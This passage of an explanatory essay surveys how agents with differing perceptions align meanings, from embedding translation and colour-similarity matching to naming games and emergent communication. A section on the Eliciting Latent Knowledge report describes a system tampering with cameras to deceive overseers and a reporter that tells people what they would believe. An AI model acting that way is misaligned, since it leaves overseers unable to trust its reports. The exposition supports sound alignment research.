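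The method was also fragile. For one pair of networks, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed any one of several parts of the training objective. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. The method also needed a lot of data. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the networks instead of a million, though it reached 81% with 50,000. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) approaches the same task with linear transformations.

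Even imperfect translations can reveal private information. Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 company emails and used an existing method to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings. For the best pairs of networks, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of the emails.

### Matching colours between people

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to compare how people experience colours. Researchers usually assume that a red patch corresponds to the same experience in everyone, then compare how people rate its similarity to other patches. Kawakita and colleagues removed the colour labels and tried to match one person's colours to another's using only the similarity ratings.

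Suppose one person rates red and orange as 1 unit apart, orange and blue as 3 units apart, and red and blue as 3.5 units apart. If another person's three unlabelled colours have the same distances between them, only one way of matching the two sets preserves those distances. Orange, for example, must match the colour that is 1 unit from one of the others and 3 units from the other.

With more colours and inexact ratings, the method looks for the best compromise. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between colours i and j for one group of people and D'ₖₗ the distance between colours k and l for another. The weight Γᵢₖ shows how strongly the method matches colour i to colour k. The method, called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

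Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D'ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

If it matches i to k and j to l, the two distances should be nearly equal.

Kawakita and colleagues collected ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, most of them probably to red and green. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so they pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time. They compared 20 random pairs of groups of each kind:

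| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Kawakita and colleagues found much less disagreement between typical and colour-blind groups when they kept the labels. In one example, the two groups' distances between colours had a correlation of 0.66. The overall arrangements were similar, but reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical group, which probably misled the matching. In simulations, matching two arrangements with a correlation of about 0.7 could give results anywhere from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

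The groups can still talk about colours when the match fails, because they can point at the same patch, which gives them a paired example. The results apply only to groups. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison between individuals would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

Kawakita and colleagues regard a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Similarity ratings from large language models can also match those of people with typical colour vision, but the researchers do not conclude that the models experience colour. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of colour-blind participants, but only 1.08% of the colours matched.

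### Why symmetry defeats the method

If red and orange were both 3 units from blue, swapping them would leave every distance unchanged, so the method could not choose between the two matchings, however accurate the ratings. If 12 colours were evenly spaced around a circle, turning the circle to any of 12 positions, with or without flipping it over, would also leave the distances unchanged. 24 matchings would then fit equally well, and only one would be right. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Allen makes the related point that two people could experience every colour differently while the relations between their colours stayed the same.

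Symmetry can also mislead vec2vec. Suppose it has to translate size and brightness into u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2 without paired examples. If the translator gets the sign of v wrong, the second robot will calculate the size as

(u − v)/√2 = ((s + b) − (s − b))/2 = b

The translator swaps brightness and size, yet it meets all four training requirements. Its outputs have exactly the right distribution because s and b are independent and normally distributed. It also preserves all similarities between blocks, and every block returns unchanged after a translation there and back.

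More unpaired data would not expose the error, but a difference between the distributions of size and brightness could. If a few blocks were enormous but none were extremely bright, a translator that swapped size and brightness would produce the wrong distribution. Two paired examples, one large block of average brightness and one bright block of average size, would together rule out every wrong rotation and reflection.

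Text embeddings and human colour ratings evidently have enough irregularities for these methods to work. But a translation that is accurate on the cases researchers can check may still be wrong on others, as the medical records showed.

### When the system's model goes beyond the cameras

This is a serious problem when a system's model includes facts that its overseers cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. Given camera images and a possible sequence of actions, a predictor predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted images look good to people.

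Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the overseers would be as easy to deceive as the robot among the radio towers. To predict the pictures correctly, the predictor would have to account for the tampering, so its internal variables should contain information that the pictures lack.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a further part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal variables. People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answers. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

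- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the reporter checks whether there is a diamond at any point inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" differ only when the camera misleads people:

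| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | diamond | no | yes |

Both reporters give the same answers on the first two rows, so training on those rows cannot separate them, and the network's inductive bias decides which one it learns. People cannot fix this by adding the third row, because they would label it wrongly if the tampering was good enough. Training on those mistakes would favour the human simulator, which reproduces them. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than a capable system can find ways round them.

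Natural latents would help only if the overseers had better observations. The diamond's presence is not redundant over two cameras that a thief can deceive, but it might be redundant over two other tests, such as weighing the object and examining it in a laboratory. Suppose the predictor assigned the same probabilities to the results of those tests as people do, and its variables explained the connection between the results. Those variables would then determine whether the diamond was there, even if nobody carried out the tests. But a predictor trained only on camera pictures may not predict the results of such tests, and the theorem doesn't provide the reporter needed to read out the answer.

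Christiano and colleagues tried to make training favour the direct translator. One idea was to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator gets more complicated the more the predictor's model differs from human concepts, while the simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, for example, even "there is a diamond" may need a very long definition.

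They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. A direct translator could use earlier variables that represent the diamond itself. But suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor's variables may then show whether the theft happens only after they show that people will notice nothing. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

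Penalising computing time seemed more promising, because a direct translator can reuse much of the predictor's computation, whereas a human simulator has to do its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues left open whether anyone could construct training questions hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center hoped to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. It also held a prize competition for proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could meet this demand by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary but still not reveal what had happened.

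EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, written some years after the original report, states that there is still no sure way to recover what a system knows and people do not. Christiano and colleagues rejected a method as soon as they found one plausible case in which it would fail. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, but they had no reason to rely on it when the cameras could not show whether the answer was true.

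## How agents that perceive differently learn to communicate

The reporter in the vault example has to put an existing model into human words. Agents can also build a vocabulary together from nothing, as long as they can point at things they both sense. Researchers study this with naming games, in which one agent names an object and another has to pick it out.

### One round of a naming game

*Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) gives exact rules for a game about colours. Each agent has its own colour categories. A category consists of one or more points in a three-dimensional colour space and responds most strongly to colours near those points. Each agent also stores links between words and categories, each with a strength from 0 to 1. No agent can inspect another's categories or links.

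Suppose robots A and B look at four chips (red, orange, green and blue), and A wants B to pick the orange one.

- A assigns each chip to the category that responds most strongly to it. The round continues only if no other chip falls into the same category as the orange one.
- A says the word with the strongest link to that category, say "wabodi". If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables.
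- B looks up the category that it links most strongly to "wabodi" and points to the chip that fits this category best.
- If B points to the orange chip, the round is a success. If B points elsewhere or doesn't know the word, A points to the orange chip. B then links "wabodi" to a category that separates this chip from the others, and creates one if necessary.

New links between words and categories start at a strength of 0.5. After a success, both robots strengthen the link they used by 0.1. A also weakens the links between "wabodi" and its other categories, and B weakens the links between its orange category and other words. If B had linked that category to both "wabodi" and "tupe" at 0.5, the strengths are now 0.6 and 0.4. After a wrong guess, both robots weaken the link they used by 0.1. Over many rounds, these rules remove most synonyms and double meanings.

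A success also strengthens the categories the robots used, while unused categories slowly fade, so the words and categories affect each other. But one success does not show that the robots have the same category. B's category might also include yellow, and the difference would become apparent only when a yellow chip lay next to the orange one.

### The Talking Heads

In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues describe the Talking Heads experiment, a large public version of the game. Its robots were pairs of steerable cameras facing a white board with coloured geometric figures. Software agents travelled over the internet between sites in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities, and used the cameras there to play. The agents started without any words or categories.

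In the first run, in the summer of 1999, the agents played 400,000 games over four months, and their number grew to just under 2,000. A shared vocabulary emerged after a few days. It lasted despite technical failures, a constant stream of new agents, and members of the public teaching the agents their own words. The agents created 8,000 words, but only about 100 stayed in frequent use, for concepts such as up, left, green and large.

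The two cameras saw the board from different angles. Some agents formed categories based on slight differences in the light, but these rarely spread because the light looked different from the other camera's position. The agents settled on words for distinctions they could make from both positions.

Some disagreements about word meanings stayed hidden for a long time. Some agents used "bozopite" to mean large in area, while others used it to mean wide. Most large figures are also wide, so these agents usually understood each other. One meaning could become dominant only when agents encountered figures that fit one meaning but not the other, such as tall, narrow ones.

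The agents depended on pointing to correct such errors. When somebody knocked a camera out of position, the pointing became unreliable and the existing vocabulary broke down. In a simulation with 20 agents, Steels and colleagues found that no vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable, but a vocabulary that had formed under better conditions survived when pointing became bad again. An agent that already knows most of the words can evidently do without some of the corrections, but the breakdowns in the real experiment show that this has limits.

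All the agents in the Talking Heads experiment had the same kind of camera and formed categories the same way, by repeatedly dividing the range of a sensor channel. Steels and colleagues report that with less uniform methods, such as neural networks, the agents' categories differed more and a consistent vocabulary was harder to reach. The experiment therefore provides evidence about agents with different viewpoints and histories, but not about agents with different senses.

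### Colour categories with and without words

Steels and Belpaeme tested whether agents need language to arrive at the same categories. They gave ten simulated agents identical colour vision and showed them sets of four colour chips, drawn from 1,269 in the Munsell system, a standard collection of colour samples. At first each agent played alone and had to find a category that applied to one chip but not to the other three. After 1,000 games the agents nearly always succeeded, but their categories differed from one agent to another.

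When the agents learned categories and words together, the hearer picked the right chip in up to 90% of games, compared with 25% for random pointing. In a third version, agents had fixed categories and did not talk. The half that was best at telling chips apart stayed, and slightly altered copies of them replaced the rest. The table gives the average difference between two agents' sets of categories, where 0 means identical, for five populations of each kind:

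| How agents got their categories | Within a population | Between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Each learned alone | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Learned together with words | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |
| Inherited, without words | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |

When agents learned alone, their categories differed almost as much from those of their own population as from those of other populations. Using words made the categories within a population nearly identical, but populations that never met still ended up with different ones. The same sensors and environment allowed several good solutions, and each population settled on one.

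The chips were spread evenly over the colours, so nothing in the environment favoured any particular set of categories. Steels and Belpaeme therefore also used colours from photographs of natural and urban scenes. Agents that learned alone from these colours developed more similar categories, but not similar enough to explain a shared vocabulary. Learning categories and words at the same time also mattered, because agents that learned categories alone first drifted too far apart to communicate well later.

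*Learning Color Words Is Slow*, a 2005 commentary, objects that agents in this game learn words faster than children do, and favours models in which a learner works out a word's meaning by comparing many situations. Another commentary, Jameson's *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, points out that the model leaves out much of the variation in how people see colours.

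### One colour-blind agent in a hundred

Jameson later studied this variation with the mathematician Natalia Komarova. Their agents named the 85 coloured caps of a standard test for colour blindness, which form a circle of hues. In each round, two agents each named the same two caps. They were supposed to give both caps the same name if the caps were close together on the circle, and different names otherwise.

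In Jameson and Komarova (2009), *Evolutionary models of color categorization. I*, all 100 agents in a population had the same kind of colour vision. Agents with normal vision divided the circle into categories of roughly equal size, but the boundaries could fall anywhere and varied from run to run. In populations of dichromats, who have two types of colour receptor instead of three, the boundaries tended to fall in certain places. Protanopes, one type of dichromat, confuse neighbouring caps between numbers 12 and 27. A boundary at cap 20 would make them misname many nearby caps, and boundaries tended to fall outside this stretch. Protanopes also confuse some pairs of caps that are far apart, such as 9 and 29, and boundaries tended to fall near these.

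The companion paper, Jameson and Komarova (2009), *Evolutionary models of color categorization. II*, mixed the two kinds of agent. A single protanope among 99 agents with normal vision was enough to produce clear peaks in the distribution of boundary positions across many runs. The agents with normal vision did equally well with any position, so a slight disadvantage for some positions could influence where the boundaries settled. The peaks were lower than in all-dichromat populations, and the mixed populations still reached nearly optimal sets of categories. Adding agents with a milder deficiency (three receptor types, one with shifted sensitivity) changed little.

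*Population Heterogeneity and Color Stimulus Heterogeneity in Agent-based Color Categorization* (Komarova and Jameson, 2007) reports an earlier, more idealised model in which a few colour-deficient agents could also change the number and size of the colour categories.

These simulations show that a vocabulary can reflect limits on perception that most of its users don't have, but not that colour-blind people have shaped the colour words of any real language.

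People with colour vision deficiencies tend to have colour categories similar to those of people with typical vision, according to *Color categories in color anomalous trichromats and dichromats* (Martin and Gegenfurtner, 2024). However, the two groups' ratings of how similar colours are can differ too much to match without labels.

### Success without shared concepts

Agents can also succeed at a naming game using symbols that don't match any concept an observer would recognise. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained two neural networks to play a game with two photographs. The sender received the photographs with the target identified and chose one of 100 symbols, which the receiver used to pick the target. Both received the photographs through the same vision network, whose upper layers are known to capture what kind of object a picture shows.

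The pair reached 100% success on new pictures, and the two networks came to represent the pictures in almost the same way, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between their pairwise similarities. But each network's correlation with its own input representation was only 0.33. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

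Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. The networks still succeeded 95% of the time, although there were no objects to name. When the experimenters made the other noise pattern the target, the sender changed its symbol in more than 99% of pairs. So a symbol probably meant something like "the one with more of this feature" rather than "avocado".

In another version, the sender and the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If one kind was a beaver, for example, each saw a different beaver. This was meant to make them communicate about beavers instead of details of one picture. They succeeded in 83% of games with pictures, but in 87% with noise. The two networks could check whether they had picked the same item, but the reward did not encourage them to sort the items as people do.

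The sender could use this strategy because it saw both pictures. In a later experiment, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, showed the sender only the target, which the receiver then had to find among 64 pictures. They used seven vision networks that differed in architecture, training method or training data. The vision networks themselves stayed fixed, and only small added layers learned to write and read messages, each a list of 16 or 64 numbers. With the longer messages, the receiver picked the right picture this often:

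| Test | Same vision network | Different vision networks | All seven trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of familiar kinds of object | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| 32 pictures of one kind of object | 47.4% | 48.6% | 36.5% |

Random choice would give 1.6% in the first two tests and 3.1% in the third. On noise, the agents did no better than chance, so they were not relying only on the kind of low-level comparison that Bouchacourt and Baroni had found. People could also make sense of the messages about some groups of similar pictures. One group showed black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds and included a drawing.

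A new vision network could join an existing community by training its own small layers while the other networks' layers stayed fixed. It learned the existing code faster than the whole community could develop a new one, and reached at least 90% accuracy with the longer messages.

The seven vision networks had different architectures, but six of them had been trained on ImageNet, and the agents also learned to communicate using ImageNet pictures. They did worse on pictures unlike those they had trained on. With close-ups of celebrities' faces, pairs with the same vision network succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 48% for pairs with different networks.

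### When the vision systems differ more

Mahaut and colleagues found no significant relation between how similarly two vision networks represented pictures and how well their agents communicated. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) found that greater differences did make communication worse. Their agents had a harder task because they did not share a reward or an error signal.

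Two agents see slightly different crops of the same photograph. The speaker proposes a caption of five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which have no meaning at first. The listener produces a caption of its own and compares how well the two fit what it sees. It accepts the speaker's caption with probability

r = min(1, P(what the listener sees | speaker's caption) / P(what the listener sees | own caption))

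If the speaker's caption fits half as well as the listener's own, for example, the listener accepts it half the time. The listener then learns from the caption it chose, and the agents swap roles, with no feedback on whether they understood each other.

One agent always used the vision network DINOv2 in its base size. The other used the same network, a smaller version of it, or a masked autoencoder (MAE), which had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The table shows how similarly the two vision networks arranged the pictures, how similarly the agents' captions arranged them, and how often one agent's caption picked out the right picture from ten for the other:

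| Second agent's vision network | Similarity of vision | Similarity of captions | Right picture out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same DINOv2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| MAE | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

Without communication, the agents with the two sizes of DINOv2 scored 9.8%, about chance. So even the most different pair developed captions that carried some visual information from one agent to the other.

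The agents with the two sizes of DINOv2 shared 39% fewer captions than the agents with identical networks, but each caption was about as specific. The pair that combined DINOv2 with MAE shared far fewer, and these covered broad and mixed sets of pictures. A shared vocabulary can also suit one agent better than the other. The captions fitted DINOv2's way of arranging pictures better than MAE's, and when Ochiai and colleagues tested whether an agent could match a picture to the right caption from its partner, the DINOv2 agent succeeded 70% of the time and the MAE agent 48%.

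Agreement was again a poor measure of success. In a version where the listener accepted every caption, the similarity of the captions was still 0.77, but mainly because the agents had almost stopped distinguishing between pictures. They used an average of only 3.5 different captions for 5,000 pictures, compared with about 91 under the normal rule.

The study had only three pairings, each trained three times, so it cannot show how communication depends on similarity in general. Its result differs from Mahaut and colleagues', probably for several reasons. Their agents sent lists of numbers instead of symbols, learned directly from each other's errors and scored almost perfectly, which left little room for differences between pairs.

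In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) gave agents different senses. The sender heard a sound, such as a dog barking, and the receiver had to find the matching picture. Messages consisted of ones and zeros. For comparison, another receiver had to find the matching sound.

| Bits per message | Sound to picture | Sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
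| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

Pitzer and Mihai conclude that agents with different senses need longer messages. Most of the evidence comes from five-bit messages, since the accuracy gap between the pairs was at most two points at every other length. The sound-to-sound pair's accuracy also fell and then rose as messages got longer, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. But the receiver that saw pictures was less certain of its choice at every length.

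Agents that shared a sense could not communicate without a shared code. Pitzer and Mihai took a sender trained with a picture receiver and paired it with a receiver that had learned to find sounds. Although both agents could hear, their accuracy was 9.2%, no better than guessing. It rose to 75% after 15 further passes through the training data and to 84% after 100. Over the same passes, the sender's accuracy with its old partner fell from 82.5% to 78% and then 71%.

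### What language conveys about a missing sense

In all these games, both agents sense the object they are talking about. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, argues that this leaves out the main use of language. In his view, language evolved because it lets people learn new categories by instruction instead of by trial and error, not because it lets agents looking at the same objects tell each other which one they mean.

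People born blind are a good test of how much instruction can teach. A team at Johns Hopkins University that included the neuroscientist Marina Bedny found that they know two bananas are likely to have the same colour, and that they understand why about as well as sighted people do (National Eye Institute, 2021). This contradicts a common intuition, which comes from the philosopher John Locke, that people born blind could learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would not really understand colour.

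Kelli, a child born blind, understood and used words such as "look", "see" and "green" at around the same age as sighted children. Blind adults distinguish "sparkle" from "flash" by how bright the light is and how regularly it recurs. They also place "red" and "green" on scales from cold to hot or from unripe to ripe much as sighted people do.

Members of the same Johns Hopkins group asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults what animals look like. The participants ordered the animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out. According to Inverse, the blind and sighted participants did equally well in most cases.

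A blind person can therefore have a good model of how colours vary across objects and what they depend on. The model predicts that two ripe bananas will both be yellow, but it doesn't provide a sensor reading of a particular shirt. To find out whether the shirt is red or green, the blind person needs help from a sighted person or a device that reads colours aloud. Either report gives the blind person a new reading, as the messages "hot" and "cold" did for the colour robot.

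Language models that learn only from text are a more extreme case, because they have no senses. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared how such models arrange colour names with a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The match was closest in the early layers, at or before layer 6, and fell by about 80% by the last layer.

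The model may still contain the information. The last layer can drop whatever the next prediction does not require, as in Shai and colleagues' small transformers, and words for similar colours can occur in quite different contexts. The match was better for descriptions with an ordinary colour term than for figurative ones, so how much a model recovers also depends on how people describe colours in text.

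An AI model can give the right colour for a word without having learned which colour people associate with it. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, 2026) compared the colours that people and AI models associate with words. When the words were nonsense, some models answered more or less at random, but many kept choosing blue. The models' errors on real words often followed the same patterns. A model biased towards blue would also be marked correct for "sky", even if it had learned nothing about the sky's colour.

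### Exchanging perceptions directly

Machines can communicate without words by sending each other what their sensors or networks produce. Mahaut and colleagues mention self-driving cars from different makers, whose vision networks may use different categories. If a bus hides a pedestrian from one car but not from another, the second car can send the first its raw camera or laser data, the features its network computed from that data, or a list of the objects it detected.

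Object lists are the shortest messages and the easiest to share, because carmakers only have to agree on what the entries mean. But they leave out evidence that was too weak for a detection. Suppose two cars have partial views of the same area, and the chance that a pedestrian is there is 10% before they look. Each car gets a reading that is four times as likely if there is a pedestrian as if there isn't. Each reading alone raises the odds of a pedestrian from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the cars report only objects with a probability above 50%, neither reports anything. If they combine the readings, and their errors are independent, the odds rise to 16:9, a probability of 64%.

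Raw data preserve this evidence, but they use far more bandwidth, and the receiving car needs software that can interpret the other car's sensors. Features can be much smaller than the raw data and still include weak evidence, but only if the sender's network has kept it.

Whatever the cars send, they must agree on where and when something was. If the sender's estimate of its heading is off by one degree, an object 50 metres away will appear almost 0.9 metres from its true position. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.5 metres for a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second. Errors this large might cause the receiving car to count one cyclist twice or put a parked car in the wrong lane.

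Features also need a common meaning. Suppose one network describes blocks by the mixtures u and v from earlier and another by size and brightness. The first network sends (0.71, −0.71) for a large block of average brightness. If the second treats these numbers as size and brightness, it will represent the block as somewhat large and rather dark.

A learned translation can fix this if both systems have observed enough of the same scenes. *Social-JEPA* used linear maps to translate between models for front and rear car cameras, and the small layers that let new networks join Mahaut and colleagues' community were in effect translations too. But no translation can restore a distinction that the sender's features have lost. Adapting to a new partner can also make communication with the old one worse, as it did for Pitzer and Mihai's sender. Because a vehicle may meet any other make on the road,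 this is a reason to set one common format and have every maker translate into it.

### Finding and repairing a mismatch

A person and a robot usually cannot exchange features, so they have to talk to find out where their perceptions differ. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) studies a controlled version of this situation, in which a person describes pictures and a machine has to work out which ones the person means. The two may say anything they like, but they can share what they perceive only through language. Because the same pictures come up repeatedly, the person and the machine can agree on terms for them.

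The terms agents use depend on their partner and on the alternatives. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (2025) notes that people playing reference games negotiate colour names and reason about what the other player will understand. "The blue one" may be a good description of a greenish patch if the other patches are red.

Suppose a person asks a robot for the red mug. The robot's camera shows two mugs, which the robot classifies as orange and brown. Neither fits the request, so the robot can tell that something is wrong. It could take the orange mug as the nearest match. Asking "Which one?" might not help, because the person might just answer "The red one".

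The robot would do better to describe the mugs by something that it and the person are likely to perceive in the same way, such as position. If the robot says that it sees one mug by the kettle and one by the sink, the person can say that the red one is by the sink. Suppose that colour alone would lead the robot to the right mug 60% of the time, and position alone 95% of the time. Here the two cues disagree, because the mug by the sink is the brown one. If errors in the two cues are independent and both mugs were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the mug by the sink are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6), or about 12.7 to 1. This is a probability of about 93%, which is high enough for the robot to point at the mug and ask for confirmation.

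If the person confirms, the robot also learns that this person's "red" can include what its camera classifies as brown, at least in this light. It can strengthen that link, as B did with "wabodi", and may not need to ask next time.

A mismatch is harder to notice when the robot finds something that fits. If it had classified the mug by the kettle as red, it would have had no reason to ask and would have brought the wrong one. The person would notice the mistake, but only because they could see which mug the robot had picked up. If the person had asked whether the mug was clean enough to use, and the robot's camera could not detect the dirt, both might have accepted a wrong answer.

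## How learning changes which signals an agent uses

The robot looking for the red mug relied more on position than on colour because position was more reliable. For quantities such as height or distance, an exact rule gives the weight each signal should get.

### Weighting signals by reliability

Suppose a robot estimates the height of a block with both its camera and its gripper. Both estimates are correct on average, their errors are independent, and the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the robot gives the camera a weight of w and the gripper a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

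w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest where its slope, 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂², equals zero, so the best weight is

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each signal's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. If the typical error is 1 cm for the camera and 2 cm for the gripper, the variances are 1 and 4, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When the camera measures 10 cm and the gripper 15 cm, the robot should estimate 11 cm. This estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 cm, lower than with either signal alone. A plain average would have a typical error of 1.1 cm, so the robot would do better to ignore the gripper than to weight both equally.

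A 2002 experiment showed that people come close to following this rule. Four people judged the height of a bar, about 55 mm high, that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. The bar was a computer simulation, so the experimenters could make the seen height differ from the felt height by up to 6 mm and add noise to the picture. People could detect height differences of about 4.7 mm by touch alone. By sight alone, they could detect differences of 2.2 mm in the clearest picture and 11 mm in the noisiest. From these thresholds, the rule predicts a weight for sight of 0.82 in the clearest picture and 0.15 in the noisiest. The weights people actually used were close to these predictions, and none of them noticed that the two heights sometimes differed.

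The noise changed at random from trial to trial, and people had only one second with each bar, so they must have set the weights within that second rather than learned them gradually. The experimenters suggested that the brain could do this without calculating any variances. A clear picture produces a sharp peak of activity among neurons that prefer different heights, and a noisy picture produces a broad one. Multiplying the activity for sight by the activity for touch gives a combined peak closer to the sharper of the two.

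### When feedback changes the weights

The rule assumes that neither signal is biased. A robot can estimate a camera's variance by measuring the same block many times, but if the camera always reads 3 cm too high, the error won't affect the variance, and the robot will give the camera too much weight. The robot needs another source of information to discover the error.

Touch can change how much people rely on different visual cues. Ernst, Banks and Bülthoff (2000), in *Touch can change visual slant perception*, reported that feeling a slanted surface increases the weight of the visual cue that agrees with touch. Atkins (2003) describes an experiment in which people looked at cylinders and grasped them. Each cylinder's texture indicated the same depth as touch, but its motion indicated a different depth. After long practice, people relied more on texture and less on motion. In another experiment,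 people placed an object flat on a slanted surface and felt whether they had got the angle right. The weight of the visual cue that agreed with this feedback rose by an average of 0.18 after 52 trials in which the cues conflicted.

It is less clear that such feedback permanently changes how people see. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* found strong but temporary effects, limited to the area near the touch. The paper suggests that people gave weight to touch itself while it was available, and notes that lasting changes in the weights of visual cues have been extremely small. People may also learn to move their hands differently without any change in what they see.

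### Learning which features matter

When objects have many features, a learner also has to find out which ones matter. *Reinforcement learning in multidimensional environments relies on attention mechanisms* (2015) studied this with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, only one of which affected the reward. With three options for each feature, there are 27 possible objects. Learning a separate value for each would take a long time, but a person who knows that only colour matters needs to learn only three. Brain scans suggested that a network of frontal and parietal areas selects the relevant features and updates the selection by trial and error.

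*Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (2017) tracked people's attention in a similar task, using eye movements and brain scans. Attention influenced both what people chose and what they learned from the result. A simple model can express both effects. Let v_d be the learned value of an object's feature on dimension d (such as colour), and let φ_d be the share of attention that this dimension gets. The person expects a reward of V = Σ φ_d v_d and, after receiving a reward r, updates each value:

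new v_d = v_d + α φ_d (r − V)

Suppose all values start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5, and a person gives 80% of their attention to colour and 10% each to shape and texture. If a red square brings a reward of 1, the value of "red" rises by 0.4 and the value of "square" by only 0.05. Attending mostly to colour speeds up learning if colour matters for the reward, but slows it if shape does, even though the person sees the shape clearly.

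Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built artificial agents with a much stricter form of attention. One agent drives a car in a simple racing game. It divides each picture into 529 small, overlapping patches, scores their importance and keeps the top ten. A tiny network then steers using the positions of these patches, not their contents. They trained the agent by evolution, repeatedly testing slightly different versions and favouring the best, because standard training methods cannot easily handle an all-or-nothing choice of patches.

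The agent learned to attend mostly to the edges of the road. Tang and colleagues then changed details of the game that did not affect the task and compared its average scores with those of two other agents, without retraining any of them:

| Change | Ten-patch agent | Agent with a world model | Agent trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 901 | 865 |
| Different colours | 866 | 655 | 505 |
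| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 615 |
| Red blob on the grass | 898 | 446 | 855 |

The second agent's world model had learned to compress pictures and reconstruct them, so it had to encode anything that took up much of the picture, whether or not it mattered for driving. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains the whole network on reward.

The ten-patch agent had learned what to look at, but only for roads like those in training. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake one. They also trained an agent from scratch with random noise in place of the grass. This agent attended only to the noise but still scored 577, probably because the gap in the noise showed where the road was.

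### Choosing what to sense

The racing agent received the whole picture and ignored most of it, but other agents choose which information to collect. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) calls sensing active when the learning system controls which sensory information it acquires. It adds that giving an agent a special action for sensing does not show that the agent has learned to use it when it needs information. According to *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (2026), animals move in order to sense, whereas engineers often avoid the need for such movement by adding sensors, such as cameras all around a car.

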